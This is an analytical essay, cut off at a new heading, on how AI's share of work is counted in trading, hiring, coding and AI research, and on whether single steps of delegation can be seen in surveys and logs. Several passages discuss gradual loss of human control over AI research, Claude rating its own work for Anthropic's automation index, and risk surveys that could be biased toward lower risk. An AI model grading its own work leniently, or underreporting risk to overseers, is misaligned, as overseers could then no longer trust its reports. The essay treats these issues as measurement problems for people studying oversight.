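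The 2% for full autonomy is a share of respondents, whereas the 2% in the 2024 survey was a share of AI use cases, as The Stack's *UK banks deploy fully autonomous AI models despite systemic risk* shows. The matching figures therefore don't show that autonomy has stood still. The rise from 75% to 86% also needs care, because the set of respondents and the scope of the questions changed, according to Legal 500's *AI In Financial Services* (2026). It also says that most of the detailed findings come from the 105 firms that answered the full survey. The 80% that have deployed AI agents, for example, are about 84 firms, not 157 out of all 196.

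Some surveys count firms that only plan to use AI, and others count only firms above a threshold. AFM's *AI in the Dutch asset management sector* (2026) reports that 53% of 323 institutions use AI or aim to within a year, so a firm can be counted before it has delegated anything. The TRADE's *Beyond the Data* reports that, in a 2025 survey, about 63% of hedge funds traded more than half of their value by algorithm and about 33% traded more than 80% that way. A fund that moved from 51% to 79% in a year would change neither figure.

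None of these figures measures the share of trades that AI decides. The closest ones count algorithms, firms, use cases, or trades that may not involve AI, and nobody can convert one count into another without knowing how many trades each firm and each algorithm makes.

### One round of hiring, four shares

People at least agree on what a trade is, but a hiring decision is spread over several stages, and AI may be involved in only some of them.

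Suppose a retailer wants to hire ten shop assistants. At the sourcing stage, software chooses which people to contact and writes the messages. *From Matching Models to Recruiting Agents* (2026), a review of AI in recruitment, lists drafting such messages among the things AI can do. People the software passes over never become applicants, so AI's share of decisions about applicants leaves out all the software's decisions at this stage.

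A thousand people apply. Software scores their résumés and rejects the 600 with the lowest scores. The other 400 get an invitation to an AI interview, like the one in *Better Together* (2025), in which AI asks a standard set of questions, follows up on the answers and writes a report for the recruiter. Only about a quarter of the people invited in that study completed the interview, which took 30 to 40 minutes. At that rate the retailer has 100 reports, and a recruiter reads them and makes ten offers. AI's share of the hiring decisions could be any of these:

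| What the retailer counts | AI's part | AI's share |
|---|---|---|
| Offers, by who made them | 0 of 10 | 0% |
| All applications, by who settled them | 600 of 1,000 | 60% |
| The same, without the 300 who skipped the interview | 600 of 700 | 86% |
| Applications in which AI played any part | 1,000 of 1,000 | 100% |

A retailer could truthfully publish the top line to reassure applicants, and a software company could publish the bottom one to impress investors.

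The retailer could also easily change its share. *From Matching Models to Recruiting Agents* describes two studies in which a human manager's review after an AI rejection improved applicants' opinion of the organisation. If the retailer added such a review, a manager would settle the 600 rejections, and the share in the second line would fall from 60% to 0%, even if the manager spent four seconds on each case and confirmed every rejection.

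### When a score counts as a decision

Lawmakers and courts have had to write attribution rules for cases like these. New York City's Local Law 144 covers automated tools that "substantially assist or replace" discretionary decisions about hiring and promotion. Under the city's rules, a tool does this if the employer relies on its score alone, gives the score more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule conclusions from other factors, including human judgement.

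The weighting test depends on how an employer lists its criteria. If an AI score has a weight of 40% and an interview has 60%, the tool falls outside the test. But the employer could make the same decisions and list the interview as two criteria, communication and experience, at 30% each. The AI score would then have the largest weight, and the tool would fall inside the test.

Employers that use a covered tool must commission a yearly bias audit, publish it and notify applicants. *Null Compliance* (Wright, Muenster and colleagues, 2024) reports that 155 student investigators checked 391 employers and found 18 audit reports and 13 notices. The share with audit reports, about 5%, does not show how many of the city's employers use AI in hiring, because an employer without a published audit may have no such tool, may have decided that its tool is not covered, or may be breaking the law. The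 journalism professor Hilke Schellmann told SHRM, an organisation for human resources staff, that the low numbers did not surprise her because employers have such wide discretion.

Official checks have not settled the matter. The New York State Comptroller called New York City's enforcement of its AI hiring law "ineffective" in December 2025, partly because the city's compliance reviews were inaccurate, according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). AI Audits USA's web page *Local Law 144 statistics* reports that city officials found one problem among 32 companies, while the Comptroller's team found at least 17 possible problems among the same companies.

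The Court of Justice of the European Union took a different approach in a case about credit. SCHUFA, a German agency, gives lenders a score for how likely a person is to repay. In *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), the court ruled that the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it, even though the lender has the last word. Verfassungsblog (2023) explains that the court relied on the German judges' description, in which a poor score leads to a refusal in almost all cases. The court left it to the German court to establish whether the score played this role for the person who sued, and MediaLaws' *The Schufa ruling* points out that the answer mainly depends on how lenders behave.

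The same data protection law mentions online recruitment alongside credit as an area where automated decisions can matter, so the reasoning is relevant to résumé scores. A recruiter who rejects 98 of every 100 low scorers is drawing on the score more strongly than one who rejects 60. The same software could therefore be making the decisions at one company and only advising at another. It could also go from advising to deciding within one company, with no change to the software, if recruiters gradually stopped disagreeing with it.

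People who worry about gradual loss of control care more about this than about who signs the letter, but it is harder to measure. A recruiter who agrees with the score 98 times in 100 may be following it, or may have read the résumés and reached the same view. Telling these apart requires comparing recruiters who see the AI's output with recruiters who don't. *Better Together* uses this kind of design in one experiment, keeping the candidates the same and varying only the information recruiters receive about them.

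These laws, rulings and audits provide rules for deciding whether a particular employer's tool counts, but none provides AI's share of hiring decisions, in New York or anywhere else. The New York evidence suggests that even whether a tool counts is difficult to check from outside.

### When AI interviews and people decide

*Voice AI in Firms* (Jabarian and Henkel, 2025) describes an experiment on real job applicants that allows a more exact answer for one stage of hiring. Applicants who had passed an initial screen were randomly assigned to an interview with a human recruiter, an interview with an AI voice agent, or a choice between the two. Human recruiters then assessed every interview and made every hiring decision, using the interview and a standardised test.

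ERE's *AI Outperformed Human Interviewers in a New Field Study* (2025) reports that the firm received 70,884 applications for 48 job postings, all for entry-level customer service work in the Philippines. The main comparison covers the 53,660 applications that went directly to a human or an AI interviewer. Applicants with an AI interviewer were 12% more likely to get an offer.

AI's share of these hiring decisions depends on the counting rule. It is zero if whoever makes the offer has made the decision, and 100% in the AI group if AI only has to have played a part. The random assignment also makes it possible to count only the offers that would not have happened without AI. For every 100 offers in the human group, an AI group of the same size would get 112, so the AI interviewer accounts for at least 12 of the 112, or about 11%. The true number could be higher, because some applicants may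 have lost an offer due to the AI interview, in which case more than 12 others must have gained one.

This third rule fits the idea of influence best, because it measures how much the AI changed who got a job. Under the other two rules, an AI interviewer would have the same share whether it changed every hiring decision or none.

Counting working hours would give a different result again. eWeek's *AI-interviewed Applicants are 12% More Likely to Get an Offer* reports that recruiters took about twice as long to review notes from AI interviews as notes from human ones. Delegating the interview therefore left people with more work at the next stage. The article also reports that nearly four in five applicants who had a choice picked the AI. At a firm that offered everyone the choice, AI's share of interviews would be close to 80%, and the applicants would have set that share.

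The third rule works only while some applicants still get a human interviewer. Once a firm has handed all its interviews to AI, it has no comparison group and can no longer work out how many of its offers depend on the AI. To keep tracking this figure, the firm would have to go on giving a small random group of applicants human interviews, and keep paying people who know how to conduct them.

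## How is AI's share of code and AI research counted?

Software gives the objector better evidence than trading or hiring does. Companies keep a history of nearly every change to their code, and several say publicly how much of it AI writes. Google has put AI's share of its new code at 25% in October 2024, 50% in the autumn of 2025 and 75% in April 2026. Steps that large are detectable. They are also coming faster, since the first 25-point rise took about a year and the second about half a year.

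As with trades and hiring, AI's share depends on the unit, the rule for crediting AI and the total it is divided by. Google counts code as AI's if AI generated it and an engineer approved it, and divides that by all its new code. The code could be measured in characters, lines or whole changes. If Google has used the same unit throughout, the rise is real whichever one it chose.

But Google's rule doesn't show how much of the job an engineer handed over. It counts a line accepted from a chatbot the same as a line from an agent that worked alone all afternoon. (An agent is an AI system that carries out a task over many steps, for example by running code and fixing the errors.) *When AI builds itself*, a report by Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, describes how the company's engineers went from copying short snippets out of a chatbot to giving agents hours of work at a time. If Google's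 engineers made a similar switch, they delegated more with each AI-written line in 2026 than in 2024, and the series understates how much delegation grew.

### One company, from 70% to 100%

Claude wrote more than 80% of the code that Anthropic merged in May 2026, meaning the code that the company added to its shared codebase. Before February 2025 the share was in the low single digits. Anthropic's chief financial officer, however, has put Claude's share at "90%-plus". In a footnote, Anthropic gives three reasons why its leaders' estimates are higher than its measurement:

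1. The leaders include scripts and experimental code. The measured share covers only lines merged to production, the code that the company actually runs.
2. The software that attributes lines to Claude misses some of them.
3. The lines not attributed to Claude include code that other programs generated automatically, so people didn't write those by hand either.

The last two reasons alone could account for the gap. Suppose Anthropic merges 1,000 lines. Its software attributes 810 of them to Claude and misses another 60 that Claude wrote. Ordinary programs generated 80, and people typed the remaining 50. The published share would be 81%, but Claude wrote 87%. If the company excluded the 80 program-generated lines from the total, Claude's share would be 870 of 920, or 95%.

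Journalists have picked different numbers from the same report. The Next Web's headline, *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*, uses the measured share, while The Decoder's uses "over 90".

In January, Fortune (2026) reported three figures for Anthropic. Boris Cherny, who created the company's coding tool Claude Code, said that AI wrote 100% of his code. A spokesperson said that AI wrote between 70% and 90% of the code across the company, and about 90% of Claude Code's own code. All three figures could be right, because the first covers one engineer, the second the whole company and the third one product.

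The denominator also matters when judging a well-known forecast. In March 2025 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said he expected AI to be writing 90% of "the code" within three to six months, without specifying whose. Redwood Research's *Is 90% of code at Anthropic being written by AIs?* charitably assumes he meant Anthropic's code, and still doubts that AI's share had reached 90% about seven months after the forecast.

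### Code that nobody handed over

AI's share of code can rise a great deal without people writing any less. According to Anthropic, its typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. Suppose an engineer merged 100 lines a day in 2024 and wrote nearly all of them herself. At eight times that rate, she merges 800. If Claude writes 80% of those, she writes the other 160, which is more than before. Her own output would fall below 100 lines only if Claude's share passed 87.5%.

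This arithmetic is rough, because the factor of eight describes a typical engineer and the 80% describes the whole company. Some of the 160 lines would also come from automatic tools. Anthropic warns that lines of code measure quantity and that the factor of eight almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. Even so, a share of 80% doesn't mean engineers have given up 80% of what they used to do.

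Some of the extra code does work that no person would have done. In April 2026 Claude made more than 800 fixes that reduced one class of errors by a factor of a thousand. The engineer in charge estimated that a person would have needed four years to do the same. Nobody at Anthropic had been doing this work, so nobody delegated it, but the fixes still count towards Claude's share of the code. An objector who uses that share to measure delegation would therefore include some work that people never handed over.

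### Why the figures don't belong on one line

Outside the companies' own statements, the best-known figures come from GitHub, which hosts most of the world's software projects. GitHub counts pull requests, which are proposals to change a project. AI agents started 17% of them in March 2026 and over 40% in September. Surveys by Sonar and JetBrains, which make tools for programmers, put AI's share of developers' code at 42% and 47% respectively.

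Researchers have also tried to identify AI's work from the code itself. Fortune describes a study in the journal *Science* that found AI wrote about 29% of Python functions on GitHub in the United States, and less in other countries. The Next Web reports that Claude Code accounts for 4.5% of public commits (saved sets of changes) on GitHub.

| Figure | Unit | It counts as AI's if | Denominator |
|---|---|---|---|
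| Google, 75% (April 2026) | New code | AI generated it and an engineer approved it | All new code at Google |
| Anthropic, over 80% (May 2026) | Lines | The company's software attributes it to Claude | Lines merged to production |
| Anthropic's leaders, 90% or more | Code, by estimate | Claude wrote it | All code, including scripts and experiments |
| GitHub, over 40% (September 2026) | Pull requests | An agent started it | Pull requests on GitHub |
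| Sonar, 42%, and JetBrains, 47% | Code, by developers' reports | Developers attribute it to AI | The respondents' code |
| *Science* study, 29% | Python functions | Researchers judge that AI wrote it | US functions on GitHub |
| Claude Code, 4.5% | Commits | Claude Code made it | Public commits on GitHub |

Going by the table, Anthropic's engineers might seem to delegate twice as much as GitHub's users. But the two figures could describe the same team on the same day. Suppose that a team makes ten pull requests:

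| Number of pull requests | Started by | Lines in each | AI's lines in each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | An agent | 50 | 50 |
| 5 | An engineer using AI | 150 | 120 |
| 1 | An engineer without AI | 50 | 0 |

AI wrote 800 of the 1,000 lines, so its share is 80% by Anthropic's unit. Agents started four of the ten pull requests, so its share is 40% by GitHub's unit. AI contributed to nine of the pull requests, which someone could report as 90%.

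Now suppose the five engineers who use AI let an agent submit their finished changes. Agents would then start 90% of the pull requests, although the same people and the same AI would have written every line. Some of the jump from 17% to over 40% on GitHub may come from a change of habit like this, and the rest may come from delegating whole tasks. The share doesn't show how much comes from each.

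Surveys can mislead because of how they weight answers, as well as because people misremember. Suppose one developer writes 100 lines and says AI wrote 20% of them, while another merges 900 lines and says AI wrote 90%. The average of their answers is 55%, but AI wrote 830 of the 1,000 lines. If the people who use AI most also merge the most code, averaging survey answers will give a much lower share than counting lines.

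Claude Code's share of commits can be misleading if the numerator and denominator count different sets of commits. The 4.5% comes from about 2.6 million commits a week, which implies about 58 million public commits in total. Anthropic says that GitHub was handling 275 million commits a week by mid-2026. Dividing 2.6 million by 275 million gives just under 1%, but this would understate Claude Code's share if, as the 4.5% suggests, the 2.6 million leaves out its commits to private projects.

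A graph that started with Google in 2024, passed through the surveys and ended with Anthropic in 2026 would rise steeply, but part of the rise would come from changes in company and unit of measurement. Figures from one organisation that keeps to one method, as Google may have done, would support the objection better.

### A scale for AI research

Besides writing code, people at AI companies choose experiments, monitor training runs and decide which results to trust. People who worry about losing control of AI care a lot about this work, because systems able to do all of it could build their own successors.

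In June 2026 the research organisation Epoch AI proposed, in *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D*, a way to track AI's share of AI research. O\*NET, the standard database of tasks in the US economy, is too coarse for this. One of its tasks for computer scientists is to analyse problems in order to develop solutions involving hardware and software, which could describe almost anything an AI researcher does. The paper therefore divides the work into more than sixty tasks and rates how automated each one is on a scale from 0 to 5. Anthropic later used the scale with the labels AL0 to AL5, where AL stands for automation level.

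| Level | Epoch AI's word for it | What AI and people do |
|---|---|---|
| AL0 | Not used | AI adds nothing |
| AL1 | Marginal | AI is occasionally handy, say for looking things up, but the work goes on as before |
| AL2 | Assists | AI speeds up parts of the task, and a person drives most of it and reviews everything |
| AL3 | Collaborates | AI does large chunks under close direction, and a person makes the decisions and puts the pieces together |
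| AL4 | Leads | AI does most of the task from a high-level request, and a person supervises, corrects and approves |
| AL5 | Autonomous | AI does the whole task with little or no human involvement |

Epoch AI calls its ratings "quite subjective", and the line between AL3, where AI collaborates, and AL4, where it leads, shows why. Suppose an engineer asks Claude to find out why a training run keeps crashing, and Claude finds the cause and fixes it. Claude collaborated if she told it which files to look at and tried each suggestion herself, and it led if she only described the crash and approved the fix. She may have started the first way and finished the second, so two raters could reasonably disagree.

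### From 15,000 tasks to one percentage

In September 2026 Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* applied this scale to the company's own work. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* reports that the company regards the result, the Anthropic R&D Automation Index, as a prototype. The Chinese technology site IT之家 explains the method in *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026). It has these steps:

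1. Anthropic sampled its work records from July 2026, including messages on the workplace chat service Slack and other documents, and drew out about 15,000 tasks in model research and development.
2. It arranged these in a tree with 542 nodes. Of these, 378 are the most specific types of task, and the other 164 are broader headings.
3. Claude investigated how people and AI carried out the tasks.
4. A separate Claude model judged the automation level on Epoch AI's scale.
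5. Anthropic worked out how much of the work had reached each level.

The results for August 2026 were:

| Attribution rule | AI's share of the work |
|---|---|
| AI does it autonomously (AL5) | 0% |
| AI at least leads (AL4 or above) | 26% |
| AI at least collaborates (AL3 or above) | Over 90% |

All three shares come from the same company, month, tasks and ratings, and differ only in the attribution rule. In the formula for a share metric, the rule is now a cut-off *k* on the scale, and aᵢ is 1 if the task's level is at least *k*. Lowering *k* can only add to the tasks counted, so the share for the same work at Anthropic rises from 0% to 26% and then to over 90%.

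Campbell (2026) makes clear in *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work* that the 90% includes the 26%. That leaves over 64% of the work at AL3 and less than 10% at AL2 or below. Averaging the levels would give a single number without a cut-off, about 3 out of 5, or roughly 60%. But this treats the move from AL0 to AL1 as being as large as the move from AL4 to AL5, and there is no good reason to think it is.

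The cut-off also affects the trend. The share at AL4 or above was below 1% in February, so by that measure AI's part in the company's research grew enormously in six months. At AL5 it presumably didn't grow at all, since the share was still zero in August. An objector who wants to show that the steps are visible would choose AL4, while someone who wanted to reassure the public that people still run the company's research could choose AL5 and quote an equally accurate figure.

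The index also explains why Claude can write over 80% of Anthropic's merged code but lead only about a quarter of its research work. If an engineer specifies what every function should do, checks each one and fits them together, Claude may write all the lines while the task stays at AL3. A line count would include all of that code, but the AL4 rule counts a task only if AI has also taken over most of the decisions about how to do it, which is closer to what people mean by delegation.

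Newspaper readers may not learn which rule produced the 26% figure. Ghaffary writes in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development* that Claude "drives" the work. On Epoch AI's scale, a person still supervises and approves the work at AL4, and the word "drive" appears only at AL2, where the human drives. Ghaffary also reports that Claude collaborates with staff on about 90% of their work. Readers who don't know that the 90% includes the 26% could wrongly add the two figures.

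### What goes on the list

Raters can rate only the tasks on the list, so the share also depends on the list. Suppose a list has a single entry for running an experiment, and AI does it at AL3. AI then leads none of the work. Now suppose somebody replaces that entry with three, though people run experiments the same way as before. AI writes the experiment's code and monitors the run, both at AL4, while a person judges whether to trust the result, with AI assisting at AL2. If the entries have equal weight, AI now leads 67% of the work. If they are weighted by working hours, and judging the result takes six hours out of ten, AI leads 40%.

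Epoch AI would split this task. It divided tasks whenever it thought AI would automate the parts at very different times, and was especially careful with those that need "taste", such as deciding whether to scale up a training method. This rule is sensible for forecasting because it keeps the easy parts of a task from hiding the hard part. But a finer list is more likely to show some tasks at a high level of automation early.

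The list may also go out of date. AI systems might share their findings without writing memos, for example, and that task would then disappear without anyone automating it. Epoch AI adds that AI might do research in ways that don't resemble human work at all, which a list of human tasks would miss. Anthropic's sample came from July 2026, but Campbell notes that its chart goes back to August 2025. If the company rated the earlier months against the July list, it would have missed anything its staff did in 2025 but had stopped doing by July.

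A sample of written records could also make AI's share look larger than it is. An agent logs every action it takes on a task, but two researchers who decide over lunch to drop a project may leave no record. Such decisions are among the least automated parts of research.

### Claude's ratings of Claude

Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* reports the company's caveats that AI companies have no standard method for such measurements and that having AI evaluate AI's work carries risks. The second is serious here because Claude both did much of the work and rated it. The ratings could be biased in either direction, and the bias could change over time. If Anthropic switched to a newer model as the rater, and that model was slightly more likely to rate a task as "led" by AI, the share would rise even if nobody delegated more.

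Some ratings by AI are easy to check. In separate research on how people use Claude Code, Anthropic had a model read each session's transcript and assign the session to one of nine kinds of work, such as fixing code or planning a change. The researchers then compared the results with automatic records, including whether the session added any lines of code. There is no similar record of who made the important decisions in a task, so AL3 and AL4 are much harder to tell apart by machine.

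Asking the staff doesn't solve the problem either. In a March 2026 poll of 130 people in Anthropic's research teams, the median answer was that they produced about four times as much with the company's newest model as they would have without AI. Anthropic thinks the true figure was somewhat lower. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, examined an earlier staff survey that Anthropic had used in a risk report. METR (2026) concluded that the survey provided little evidence because of its sample size, the wording and coarseness of its questions, and because people find it hard to estimate such things accurately.

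METR has since spent 11 weeks looking at Anthropic's research from the inside. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that staff with access to the most capable internal model said they were about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI. The benchmark scores of Anthropic's models had been rising 1.9 times as fast as before October 2025. Neither number is a share of the work. They don't contradict each other, since the first is about individual employees and the second about the company's progress over time, but they show how much estimates of AI's contribution to research can differ.

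Outsiders can't check much of this. METR writes in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence its evaluators found most informative, to avoid helping other developers go faster, and that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations even for people who had seen it. In a statement in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish defends the redactions. He agrees that AI is speeding up the company's research but says it is hard to tell exactly how much.

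Google's 75% and Anthropic's 80% have the same weakness, because the companies hold the records and choose the counting rules. *When AI Builds AI*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, says evidence on automated AI research depends almost entirely on "patchy, voluntary releases of information from companies". Anthropic plans to let independent evaluators work inside the company and monitor metrics such as the index. The evaluators could have people rate a random sample of the 15,000 tasks without seeing Claude's ratings, and compare the two sets. If the human raters put many of the "led" tasks at AL3, the 26% would fall, perhaps by more than it had grown in several months.

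## Can a single step be seen in the figures?

AI's share of the code at Google and Anthropic rose by tens of percentage points, which is noticeable without statistics. But a single step is usually much smaller. The objector's first premise is about single steps, and a share can rise visibly over a year without any one step being visible in the figures.

Whether a step shows up depends on the figure's resolution, the smallest change distinguishable from noise. In a survey, some of the noise is sampling error. The U.S. Census Bureau's *Business Trends and Outlook Survey Methodology* (2026) defines this as the difference between the survey's estimate and the result of a complete census under the same conditions. One sample of firms may contain more AI users than another, so the estimates can differ even if AI use has not changed.

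The standard error measures the usual size of this error. If *n* firms picked at random answer a question and a share *p* of them say yes, the standard error is √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*). About 95% of such samples give an estimate within 1.96 standard errors of the true share. With 5,062 respondents and a share of 50%, that is a margin of 1.4 points either way. Pew Research Center's *Methodology* (2026) reports a margin of 1.6 points for a survey with that many respondents. Pew's margin is probably wider because it sampled some small groups more heavily and then weighted them back down, which reduces precision.

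### How many answers a small step takes

Suppose 20% of firms used AI last year and a statistician wants to know whether the share is now 21%. If nothing has changed, she wants at most a 5% chance of reporting a change (the significance level). If the share really has risen to 21%, she wants an 80% chance of detecting it (the power). The true change *d* then has to be at least 1.96 + 0.84 = 2.8 standard errors of the difference between the two surveys, so each survey needs

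*n* = 2.8² × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / *d*²

answers, where *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the old and new shares. Starting from 20%, this gives:

| Change in the share | Answers needed in each survey |
|---|---|
| 5 points | 1,100 |
| 1 point | 25,600 |
| 0.1 point | 2.5 million |

Because the formula squares *d*, detecting a step a tenth of the size takes a hundred times as many answers.

In a country with six million firms, one more adopter raises the share of adopters by 0.000017 percentage points. Under the formula, detecting that change would take about 90 trillion answers, so no sample survey can register a single firm's decision. The firm's managers know what they did. Only people who rely on the survey can't detect the step, but they include most of the public and usually the government.

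### What a large survey of firms can register

The US Census Bureau's Business Trends and Outlook Survey is one of the best surveys of firms. Each year the Bureau picks about 1.2 million businesses and divides them into six panels. It contacts one panel of about 200,000 every two weeks, so each panel is contacted every twelve weeks. Bonney, Breaux and colleagues (2026) report in *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* that around 10% of those contacted answered over six waves from November 2025 to February 2026. The survey received about 117,000 answers in that period, or roughly 19,500 per wave.

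With that many answers and a share near 20%, the standard error is about 0.3 points. Two waves could differ by 0.8 points through chance alone, and the true share would have to move by about 1.1 points for the survey to have an 80% chance of detecting the change. The survey is probably less precise than this, because the Bureau weights the answers. It estimates its standard errors by splitting the sample into ten groups and seeing how much the result changes when each group is left out.

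Adoption moves more slowly than that. *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks*, a table of the Bureau's results by the consultancy Kent Applied, gives 17.3% of firms for the two weeks ending 16 November 2025, 21.8% for late July 2026 and 24.6% for early October. The 23 steps from the first figure to the last average 0.3 percentage points. The share rose in 14 of them, fell in five and stayed level in four.

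The largest single change was a fall of 1.4 points, from 18.9% in late January to 17.5% in early February. That many firms probably did not give up AI in two weeks. The two survey waves went to different panels of firms, and the panel that reported 17.5% in February had reported 17.3% twelve weeks earlier, so its use had, if anything, gone up a little.

Figures for a single industry are noisier still. The think tank EIG puts the standard errors for sectors at about 1 to 3 percentage points. In health care and social assistance, the share of firms using AI went from 21.6% to 18.6% and back to 21.8% within four weeks. If these figures were exact, about one in seven of the sector's AI-using firms would have stopped in one fortnight, and slightly more firms would have started in the next.

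The U.S. Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026) finds no statistically significant change in AI use from December 2025 to May 2026 among firms with fewer than 20 employees, or in the information and finance sectors. Some of those firms surely adopted AI in those months, but too few to distinguish from chance variation in the survey.

Averaging helps the objector. The national figures, averaged in blocks of six waves, are 17.9%, 18.9%, 20.8% and 23.3%. Each block has over 100,000 answers, enough to detect a change of about half a point, so all three rises are well beyond chance. But each block takes twelve weeks to collect, and the average cannot show which of those weeks, let alone which firms, the rise came from.

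### Seven points from a few words

Until October 2025 the Census Bureau asked firms whether they had used AI in "producing goods or services". From November it asked about "any of its business functions". The St. Louis Fed's *Measuring AI Adoption among Firms* (2026) shows the measured rate climbing slowly to about 10% under the old question and jumping to 17% under the new one. Firms could now count AI they were already using in marketing, administration and finance. A government shutdown had also stopped the survey for six weeks, so a little of the jump may be real growth over that time.

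The change of wording moved the figure by about 7 points. Adoption moved it by 4.5 points over the next eight months and did not add 7 until early October 2026. A single line drawn through the whole series would show the biggest step in delegation to AI at a time when little had actually changed.

The Bureau changed the question again in October 2026, after an executive order told federal agencies to replace "artificial intelligence" with "Super Intelligence". The blogger Simon Willison (2026), in *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”*, quotes the new question, which adds that the technology was "formerly referred to as" AI. IBTimes UK's *More US Businesses Say They 'Do Not Know' Whether They Use AI* reports how the answers changed from the previous wave:

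| Answer | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | 24.6% | 24.2% |
| No | 65.8% | 61.9% |
| Do not know | 9.6% | 13.9% |

The share saying yes fell slightly, but if we leave out the firms that did not know, it rose from 27.2% to 28.1%. Nobody has established that the new name caused more firms not to know, and in the next wave the share saying yes was 25.0%. A step of half a point is smaller than the difference made by counting or leaving out the firms that don't know.

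The Bureau calls errors like these nonsampling error, which includes differences in how people interpret a question. Such errors can be very large, and collecting more answers does not reduce them. *Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026) surveyed nearly 6,000 executives in the US, UK, Germany and Australia and found that 69% of firms use AI. The St. Louis Fed attributes much of the gap between such surveys and the Census Bureau's to how they weight the answers. Weighting also matters within the Bureau's survey. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* reports that 18% of firms used AI in the winter of 2025–26, but those firms employed 32% of the workers. The Federal Reserve (2026) compared 16 surveys whose estimates of work-related AI use in mid-2024 ranged from about 5% to 40%.

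An error that stays the same from one survey wave to the next does little damage to a comparison over time. If firms that use AI are always more likely to answer, the measured share of firms using it will be too high every time but may still rise at about the right rate. Errors that change are the problem for the objector, and AI changes quickly enough that survey writers have good reason to keep rewriting their questions, which can change the error.

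### Records of every case

A complete log has no sampling error. If Claude Code makes one more public commit, GitHub's records contain one more. An exchange that records every order can identify the first order a new algorithm sent. Where such logs exist, the objector is right that even the smallest steps can be measured.

But the smallest change a log can show still depends on how it attributes code to AI. Suppose AI writes 85% of a company's code in both June and July, and the attribution software misses 5% of AI's lines in June and 4% in July. The published share rises from 80.8% to 81.6%, although nobody has delegated more.

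The mix of work also varies from month to month. Suppose the benefits office decides 100 claims a month, and each has a 40% chance of being the kind the system handles. The log will count AI's claims exactly, but the count will usually fall between 30 and 50. A manager who sees the count rise from 40 to 41 can't tell whether the office has handed over more of its work. To tell a 41% chance from a 40% chance reliably, she would need about 38,000 claims in each month.

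A reader would not need statistics to see a step if the office recorded it directly, for example by noting that from 1 March the system also decides claims under €500. The monthly share of claims decided by the system shows only how the step affected the count, so anyone who publishes only that share leaves out the step itself.

### Sixteen answers

Statistics aside, a question can be too coarse to detect a change. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* gives an example. In February 2026 Anthropic argued that its model Claude Opus 4.6 was not close to automating its research. The model had done too well on most of the company's autonomy tests for them to be informative, so Anthropic relied mainly on a survey of 16 staff members.

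The key question was whether the model could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to the software around it. The lowest available answer was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)". An employee who put the chance at 1% had to give the same answer as one who put it at 49%, so the survey result would have been the same even if the whole staff had moved from 1% to 49%.

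More respondents would not have helped with this. METR rates the coarse answers as a significant issue and the small sample as a minor one. It recommends offering an answer such as "Very unlikely within 3 mo (<1% chance)", or letting people give any percentage. The small sample still limits the survey. Even if 16 randomly chosen employees all chose the lowest answer, it would be statistically plausible that up to 17% of their colleagues would choose a different one.

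Five of the 16 first chose a different answer. Anthropic followed up and reported that these people had been thinking of a different or easier threshold, or had become more pessimistic on reflection. One of the five never directly answered the question. METR had no reason to think Anthropic had pressed them hard, but pointed out that following up only with people whose answers implied more risk could bias the result toward lower risk. METR still agreed, based on other evidence including its own tests, that the risk from this model was very low.

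### Large steps and the choice of interval

The objector can drop the claim about tiny steps and argue that the real steps are large. In Anthropic's index, the share of research work that AI leads rose by about 25 points between February and August 2026, which is large enough to notice.

How large the steps are, however, depends on how often someone looks. If the share rose evenly, the same 25 points would look like this:

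| Interval between readings | Size of each step |
|---|---|
| Half a year | 25 points |
| A month | 4.2 points |
| A week | 1 point |
| A day | 0.14 points |

If S(*t*) is the share at time *t*, the step over an interval *h* is S(*t* + *h*) − S(*t*), which for a smooth rise is roughly the rate of increase times *h*. Choosing a short enough interval makes the step as small as one likes. The objector who reads the figures every six months therefore sees larger steps than the pessimist who reads them every day, though the rise is the same.

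Shorter intervals also make the steps harder to measure. If Anthropic drew a fresh random sample of 15,000 tasks for each reading, the smallest change it could reliably detect would be under half a point at a share of 1%, and about 1.4 points at the 26% reached in August. So even if every rating were right, it could reliably detect weekly steps of 1 point early in the rise, but not after the share passed about 10%.

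The share may not have risen evenly. If staff received a new model one Monday and immediately let it lead hundreds of kinds of task, the daily figures would show a jump, and so would hourly ones. We can't tell such a jump from a steady climb with two readings six months apart, but we might with weekly readings set beside the dates when staff got new models.

The size of a step also depends on whose total it belongs to. When the retailer with a thousand applicants buys software that rejects 600 of them, AI's share of those decisions goes from 0% to 60% in a day. The manager who signs the contract knows she is taking a large step, but it is too small to show up in a national survey. The objector is therefore right that many steps are large and obvious to the people who take them, though this does not make them visible to anyone else.

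The argument about small steps depends on how much changes from one choice to the next. The retailer's manager chose all 60 points at once and could have refused them. At Anthropic, engineers may make many of these choices task by task, each letting Claude take the lead. With 15,000 tasks of equal weight, each such choice adds less than a hundredth of a point. The company's directors can read in August that the share has risen by 25 points, but by then their staff have already made the change. The directors could refuse the next 25 points as a whole only if somebody proposed them together before Claude took the lead on those tasks.

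## Does a rising share mean that people have less control?

Claude led 26% of Anthropic's research work in August 2026, up from under 1% in February. Even if that figure were exact, it would measure only how much of the work Claude led, so the company's directors could not tell from it alone whether they had less control over the research than before. They would also need to know the share's validity, meaning how closely it tracks human control.

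### When AI writes all the code

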